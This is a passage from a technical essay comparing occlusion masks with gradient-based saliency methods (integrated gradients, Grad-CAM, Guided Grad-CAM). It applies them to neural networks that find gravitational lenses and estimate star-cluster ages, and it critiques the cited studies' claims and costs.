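Two other results illustrate that a network can't always use all the Shannon information in its input. When Aymerich and colleagues converted the maps into their Fourier transforms, which contain exactly the same information in the form of waves, the estimates became much worse. They also had four maps for each patch of sky, showing matter at different distances. Adding the four together made no significant difference, but presenting them in random order made the estimates worse, even though the separate maps contain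 at least as much information as their sum. Convolutional networks are good at finding local patterns in ordinary images, and retraining one shows only what it can learn from the input in that form.

### Computing time and substitute cues

Producing the star-cluster curves required training 800 networks, five for each of 40 disk sizes in each of four combinations of filters and clusters. Every five networks took about 20 minutes to train, for a total of around 53 hours on a machine with two powerful graphics processors. The networks and data set were small, so training was fast; if each network had taken a day, the same curves would have taken more than two years. Testing one trained network with 40 disk sizes takes only about 52,000 runs, one per disk size for each of about 1,300 test images. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each.

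Retraining takes a lot of computation, so testers are tempted to train only one network per mask. Hemelings and colleagues did so for the cup-to-disc ratio, though they trained three for glaucoma. Aymerich and colleagues also trained only one per degradation, and they note that their error bars leave out the variation between training runs. Small differences between neighbouring points on such a curve could therefore be due to chance. Training a few networks on images with disks of random size, then testing them at every radius, would take less computation. These networks would have been trained on black disks, but they would have to divide their capacity among many tasks and might do worse at each than a specialised network.

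Substitute cues are a harder problem, because more computing does not remove them. A network learns to use whatever predicts the label, so once the best evidence is masked, it will pick up weaker evidence that the original may have ignored, such as a patient's age or the texture of a particular galaxy. Retraining the lens-finders on images masked with a 2-arcsecond disk would carry the same risk. If a retrained Network B still recognised many lenses, it might be using the outskirts of the large elliptical galaxy, which are rarer among its negative examples. The result would not show that the original network used them. Network A has fewer such shortcuts, because its lenses and non-lenses contain the same kind of galaxy. Retraining it would be a good way to find out how much of its fall to a score of 0.12 was due to the black disk.

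To find out whether the original network uses a substitute cue, the tester has to change that cue and leave the main evidence in place. For the star clusters, the tester could keep the central 24 pixels of a young cluster's image and replace the rest with the surroundings of an old cluster. If the original network's estimate moves towards the older age, the network uses the surroundings. The swap needs no retraining and leaves no blank area, but it creates a seam. Swapping in the surroundings of another cluster of the same age would show how much the seam alone changes the estimate.

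## Comparison with gradient-based saliency maps

Occlusion requires the tester to choose what replaces the hidden pixels. Gradient-based saliency maps instead use derivatives of the network's output, which training software already computes when it adjusts the weights. They are quick to make and mostly avoid the problem of choosing a fill value, but they describe a different kind of change from hiding pixels.

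### Plain gradients and gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the output near an image x₀ by a linear function:

f(x) ≈ w · x + b, with w = ∂f/∂x at x = x₀

Each number in w is the slope of the output with respect to one input value. Each map was made by running the image through the network, propagating the derivative of the class's logit back to the pixels, taking absolute values, and keeping the largest one across the colour channels at each pixel. A pixel is bright in the map if a tiny change in its brightness would change the logit a lot. Because the absolute value removes the sign, a spiral arm that counts against a lens can look the same as an arc that counts for one.

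Gradient-based saliency maps can use the logit instead of the softmax score, because the score can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. In a two-class lens-finder, gradient maps of the score and of the difference between the two logits have the same pattern for a single image. Averages over many images differ because saturation shrinks the score's gradient in images the network classifies by a wide margin.

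Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value and keeps the sign:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear network, multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives the drop in output when the pixel is set to zero. For other networks, it assumes that the slope stays the same between the pixel's current value and zero. Ancona and colleagues note that the multiplication often makes maps sharper, but some of this sharpness may come from the image itself. In a lens cutout, the bright core of the galaxy would stand out even if the slope were the same everywhere.

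### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaced the slope at one point with its average along a path. The path starts at a baseline image b, usually black, and leads in a straight line to the real image x:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ at b + t(x − b) dt, from t = 0 to 1

Integrated gradients fades in the whole image at once from a baseline, whereas a single-pixel occlusion test changes one pixel and leaves the rest in place. In practice, the tester computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along this path and averages them. The values in the map should add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the network's outputs for the image x and the baseline b. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Comparing the sum with f(x) − f(b) shows whether the tester used enough points.

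The baseline has some of the same problems as a fill value, since the network may never have seen a half-faded image. Normalising each image after fading it towards zero also spoils the calculation, because dividing by its standard deviation undoes the fading. The network then receives the same input at every point except t = 0, and the map adds up to zero. Fading the image after normalising it avoids this.

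### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, usually the last. If Aₖ(i, j) is the response of feature map k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions, the steps are:

1. Compute the slope of the class's logit with respect to every Aₖ(i, j).
2. Average the slopes over positions to get one weight per feature map: aₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σ aₖAₖ(i, j)).
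4. Stretch L to the size of the image.

A location scores highly if it activates features that support the class. Step 3 removes evidence against the class, but *Grad-CAM*, the paper that introduced the method, also describes a variant that reverses the signs to show this evidence.

The single weight in step 2 is exact for networks that average the last feature maps over all positions before a linear layer. The lens-finders of Jacobs and colleagues have fully connected layers, which can weight the same response differently at the centre and at the edge. If a feature map responds both to arcs and to a blue galaxy in the corner, and the fully connected layers give no weight to the corner, Grad-CAM would still mark the galaxy because it gives both responses the same weight.

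### Why one map is noisy and the other coarse

The gradient varies erratically between neighbouring pixels, which explains the noise in plain gradient maps better than the small contribution of each pixel, the cause Jacobs and colleagues propose. If small contributions were the only problem, multiplying the map by a constant would fix it. Max pooling passes the gradient back only to the largest response in each block, and ReLU, a function that replaces negative responses with zero, blocks it wherever the response was negative.

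Suppose the network's output has a slope of 5 with respect to one pixel's brightness and −4 with respect to that of an equally bright neighbour. Both pixels look important in a map of absolute values, but dimming them together changes the output only as much as a slope of 1 would. Blur makes neighbouring pixels in telescope images brighten and dim together, so the large separate slopes reflect differences between neighbours that rarely occur in real images. A ring mask covers both pixels, so their opposite effects largely cancel. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based maps of Inception V3, a large photograph classifier, varied more from pixel to pixel than occlusion maps and often had the wrong sign.

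Grad-CAM maps look smooth because they are interpolated from late feature maps, which have few positions, and interpolation adds no detail. In VGG-16, a common photograph classifier, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions for a 224-pixel image, so each position is 16 pixels wide when the map is stretched to the size of the image.

### A large effect with a gradient near zero

The made-up lens with 150 arc pixels shows what saturation does to these methods. Its logit gap is 6 with the arc and −2 without it. If the baseline is an image without the arc's light, the methods give the following values:

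| Method | One arc pixel, score | Whole arc, score | Whole arc, logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.00013 | 0.02 | 8 |
| Hiding one pixel at a time, drops added up | 0.00014 | 0.02 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0059 | 0.88 | 8 |
| Hiding the whole arc | – | 0.88 | 8 |

On the score scale, gradient times input misses nearly all of the arc's effect because the score is almost flat at a gap of 6. Integrated gradients includes the steep part of the curve, which its path crosses while the arc is still faint. On the logit scale, all four methods agree because this example has no other nonlinearity.

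Real networks can also saturate before the last layer, and using logits does not help there. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat once x exceeds 1. Let x be the total brightness of two arcs, each of brightness 1. The slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input are zero for both arcs. Hiding either arc alone also changes nothing, but hiding both with a disk lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients assigns ½ to each arc.

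Integrated gradients can miss a region that a mask would find, though. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3. If these are the brightnesses of an arc and a lens galaxy, the network needs both. The arc is fainter than the galaxy all along the path, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the arc and nothing to the galaxy. Yet hiding the galaxy lowers the output to zero. The Shapley value would be ½ for each, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer either integrated gradients or the Shapley value here. The mask gives the relevant answer for someone who wants to know whether the lens-finder needs the galaxy.

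### Grad-CAM and the disk curve for lens-finders

Jacobs and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps of two lenses with the disk result for Network A. Light out to several arcseconds is highly salient in the maps, whereas the caption puts 90% of the relevant information within 2 arcseconds, a number that disagrees with their text. They conclude that the information is more concentrated in the centre than the Grad-CAM maps may indicate, but acknowledge that each map describes one image while the disk result is statistical.

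Two lenses are too few to compare well with an average over a test set, especially since the paper does not give their Einstein radii. If both had unusually wide arcs, their maps should extend farther than average.

The coarse grid could explain the difference even if the two lenses were typical. Suppose all the saliency were in a single cell centred on the lens. After bilinear interpolation, 97% of it would fall within 2 arcseconds of the lens if the cells were 2 arcseconds wide, but only 48% if they were 4 arcseconds wide (about 7 cells across the cutout). Jacobs and colleagues do not give the size of the last feature map, so the width of the salient region may depend more on the network's pooling layers than on the evidence the network uses.

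The disk curve has the opposite weakness, since it would hardly show evidence beyond 2 arcseconds, however much there was. Network A's mean score is already 0.12 at that point, so hiding the rest of the image can lower it by at most another 0.12. The ring curve avoids this problem because it leaves the centre visible, and it fell by more than 10% only for inner radii between 0.5 and 1.7 arcseconds. The conclusion about the centre is therefore probably right, but the comparison with two Grad-CAM maps adds little support.

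### A fairer comparison

A fairer test would use the same lenses, the same network and the logit gap for both methods. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros is the best candidate, because its total has a clear meaning. The tester would make a signed map of each lens, centre it on the lens galaxy, average the maps and add up the values inside each radius:

G(r) = (sum of the average map within r) / (sum of the whole average map)

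The corresponding disk curve is the mean drop in the logit gap when a disk of radius r is masked, divided by the mean drop when the whole image is set to zero. By completeness, the saliency curve has the same denominator. Both curves start at 0 and reach 1 when they include the whole image, so the tester can compare them at every radius.

If the pixels' contributions add, the curves coincide. If the network multiplies the brightness of a central pixel by that of an outer one, the disk mask attributes the whole product to the centre, integrated gradients attributes half, and an inverse disk, which shows only the centre, would attribute none. If all interactions are such products of two pixels, G(r) lies exactly halfway between the curves from the two masks. A large departure from this pattern would suggest more complicated interactions or a response to the edge of the disk.

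Keeping the gradients' signs matters because so many pixels lie outside the disk. A 2-arcsecond disk contains 182 of the 10,000 pixels. If each of those had an absolute gradient of 1 and every other pixel had noise of 0.01, the noise would still make up 35% of the summed absolute gradient. Signed noise tends to cancel when the tester averages thousands of maps.

Grad-CAM computes its map on a coarse grid, so comparing it with the disk result requires an additional correction. The tester could downsample the disk map to the same grid, upsample it to full size and then compare the two maps. Summing both maps by radius also avoids comparing the saliency of single pixels with the loss caused by masking a whole ring.

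### Guided Grad-CAM maps of double lenses

Wilde and colleagues applied a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, to OU-200. It restores fine detail by multiplying the stretched Grad-CAM map by a second map from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradient values back through the layers. They displayed the pixels where the product was at least 0.05, and most of these lay on arcs and rings. In four of six simulated images with two rings, the map included parts of both.

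They also tested four real lenses, each with two background sources. The map marked both sets of arcs only for SDSS J0946+1006. For SDSS J1148+1930, it marked large sections of the arcs. They describe SL2SJ02176-0513 twice, once as having large marked sections and once as having small ones. The second description probably belongs to the remaining lens, HSC J142449-005322.

Occlusion maps of the same network allow a rough comparison. Both methods highlighted much of the ring in J1148+1930. In the occlusion map of J0946+1006, the upper arc counted mainly as evidence against a lens and the lower arc as evidence for one, while Guided Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the brightest arc. Guided Grad-CAM discards negative values, so it could not have shown an arc that counted against the class.

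The grid is a problem here too, because stretching the Grad-CAM map over the full image roughly doubles distances from the centre. OU-200's last convolutional layer has only 6 by 6 positions for an image 20 arcseconds wide, so each cell covers 3.3 arcseconds after stretching. But the convolutions have no padding, so each layer trims the edges of the map. Given the layer sizes, neighbouring cells respond to windows whose centres are only 16 pixels, or 1.6 arcseconds, apart. A pixel 4 arcseconds out therefore receives the Grad-CAM value of a window centred about 1.9 arcseconds out. The lens-finders of Jacobs and colleagues would have a similar fault if their convolutions were unpadded, which would make the salient region look too wide.

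The fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM may also depend little on the class. *Grad-CAM* reports that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph. When 43 people tried to identify which of two objects a map was for, they were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM. Maps that outline the arcs in a lens image could therefore partly reflect bright edges that would appear for either class. Making the same maps for the non-lens class would test this.

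### Agreement with occlusion

*Grad-CAM* used occlusion maps as a reference for judging other methods. It ranked the regions of 2,510 photographs by each method and correlated these rankings with the occlusion rankings.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP, which traces the output back through the most active units | 0.220 |
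| CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than all existing methods. This claim is too strong, because the comparison leaves out the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and the correlations with occlusion maps are low. A rank correlation of 0.254 means that one ranking accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

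Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps, which change with the size and fill of the mask. Correlating two occlusion maps made with different masks would show how much agreement is possible. Grad-CAM also sets all evidence against the class to zero, so it cannot rank the regions that provide such evidence.

Ancona and colleagues tested the methods against the effect of hiding many pixels, using a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every set of n input values, its attributions add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero:

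Σ Rᵢ over the set = f(x) − f(x with the set at zero)

An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n if the attributions of any n inputs sum to the change in the network's output when those inputs are set to zero. Single-pixel occlusion satisfies it for n = 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros satisfies it when n is the total number of inputs, a case known as completeness. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied can satisfy it for every n unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per pixel cannot represent how pixels interact.

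"Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for deep neural networks" compares single-pixel occlusion with gradient-based methods on networks for handwritten digits, small photographs, ImageNet photographs and film reviews. Ideally, a method's scores for any set of inputs add up to the change in the network's output when that set is removed, so the paper measures the correlation between the two over random sets. For single-pixel occlusion, this correlation fell as the sets grew. Single-pixel occlusion best identified the few most important inputs, but the paper recommends methods such as integrated gradients for effects that involve many inputs. In one digit network, gradient times input came closer to single-pixel occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did. In a shallow text network that was nearly linear, all the methods performed equally well.

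These sets were scattered at random, so they do not show how well a gradient map predicts the effect of a ring. A random set usually leaves some pixels of each feature visible, but a ring can remove a whole arc. The tester could add up the attributions under each ring and plot the sums against the measured drops in the logit gap. If the two matched closely, one gradient map per image could replace the masks in later tests of the same network.

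### Sanity checks, causes and correlations

Poolpol and colleagues recall the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues, which showed in 2018 that saliency methods can be insensitive to a network's weights or labels. If a map hardly changes when random weights replace the trained ones, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. It may just outline the edges of whatever is in the picture.

Ring tests could use the same check. Even an untrained network may react more to a blank ring over a bright galaxy than to one over dark sky, because covering the galaxy changes the input more. A ring curve from a network with random weights would show how much of the dip comes from the image's brightness.

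Another example shows that a plausible map need not explain the network's decision. *Grad-CAM* describes a photograph of a dog and a cat, altered slightly so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM map for "dog" still marked the dog, although the score for that class was about 10⁻²⁰. The paper presents this as robustness, but it also means that the map can locate dog features that have no visible effect on the result. Hiding the dog could hardly lower such a small score. To learn why the network classified the image as an airliner, the tester would have to measure the "airliner" score instead.

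*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) calls gradient-based maps correlational and says that occlusion gives stronger causal evidence. This distinction is too sharp for the plain gradient, which gives the exact effect of a tiny change to a pixel because a trained network is a fixed function. Integrated gradients averages such effects along a path. Occlusion makes a larger change, and the effect of a tiny change may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole arc. The criticism fits Grad-CAM better, because Grad-CAM multiplies averaged gradients by activations, and the result generally does not equal the effect of any particular change to the image.

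### Deletion and insertion scores

A deletion score is the area under a deletion curve, so a lower score is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used these two measures and eight others to compare 14 existing methods and a new one. The table gives results for two ResNet-50 networks, one for ImageNet photographs and one for cross-sectional scans of the retina.

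| Method | Photographs, deletion | Photographs, insertion | Retina, deletion | Retina, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.285 | 0.507 | 0.316 | 0.930 |
| Plain gradient | 0.115 | 0.365 | 0.443 | 0.675 |
| Gradient times input | 0.101 | 0.373 | 0.490 | 0.673 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.078 | 0.368 | 0.250 | 0.692 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.088 | 0.367 | 0.261 | 0.667 |

On photographs, occlusion had the worst deletion score of all 15 methods, but its insertion score was much better than those of the four gradient-based methods in the table. On retinal scans, it beat the plain gradient on both measures but beat integrated gradients only on insertion. It is unclear why deleting pixels in the order ranked by the plain gradient lowers the network's score so quickly on photographs. The speckled masks this produces might be the reason, but Grad-CAM maps are smooth and show the same pattern.

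Occlusion's poor deletion score is surprising because the deletion test should favour it. Both methods hide pixels and measure the drop in the class score. If they use the same patches and fill, the patch with the highest occlusion value is by definition the best one to delete first. Artefacts should also help occlusion on this test. If a patch's blank edge disrupts the network's prediction, the patch gets a high occlusion value, and deleting it lowers the class score for the same reason.

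This advantage can disappear after the first few patches, because occlusion gives low values to redundant patches. Guo and colleagues also used a coarse occlusion mask, a 50-pixel square that moved 25 pixels at a time, while the deletion test removed 3,136 pixels per step. Their results don't show how a finer mask would perform.

Poolpol and colleagues found in 2026 that the value used to fill masked patches could change the ranking of the best gradient-based methods on breast MRI scans. With black patches, a method that combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights had a deletion score of 0.346, against 0.347 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). With patches set to the image's lowest intensity, Grad-CAM scored 0.323 and the combined method 0.327. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, so the two methods are about equally good in this test.

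The choice of class mattered much more. When they averaged Grad-CAM maps over all three classes and excluded the patches inside the transformer, the deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random order. A map that performs well for one class can thus lose most of its advantage over random order when it is averaged with maps for other classes. They did not test occlusion as a saliency method, so their study does not show whether occlusion is more faithful than Grad-CAM.

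Sundararajan and colleagues had already concluded that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty map from a faulty network or an unnatural test image, so they turned to mathematical requirements such as completeness. The example with the arc and the galaxy shows that these requirements do not settle the choice either.

### Cost, access and the choice of a centre

The methods differ widely in cost and in what the tester needs to run them.

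| Method | Work for one 100 by 100 image | Needs the weights | Finest detail | Needs a centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel masks | 10,000 runs | No | One pixel | No |
| Ring masks | About a dozen runs | No | Width of the ring | Yes |
| Plain gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Yes | One pixel, but noisy | No |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Yes | One pixel | No |
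| Grad-CAM | One forward and part of a backward pass | Yes | One cell of a late layer | No |

A dozen runs per lens are enough to test ten rings, each 5 pixels wide, and an unmasked baseline. For 5,000 lenses, that is 60,000 runs, compared with 50 million for single-pixel maps, so rings remove most of the computation that occlusion requires. In timings by Guo and colleagues for the retinal network, coarse square masks took 170 milliseconds per image, compared with 104 for integrated gradients, 10 for Grad-CAM and 9 for the plain gradient.

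Someone without the weights could estimate a gradient by changing each pixel slightly, but this takes about 10,000 runs for a one-band image and four times as many for the four-band lens cutouts. Rounded scores may also hide the effect of such small changes.

Ring masking takes little computation only if the tester knows where to put the ring. In the simulated Euclid images that Wilde and colleagues used, the lens can be anywhere in the frame, so the tester would first have to find its centre. A gradient-based map needs a centre only if the tester wants to sum it by radius, and it can reveal a cue that nobody thought to mask.

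*Grad-CAM* gives an example of such a discovery. The researchers trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images per class from a search engine. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same and retrained the network. Its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, which is evidence that the problem suggested by the maps was real.
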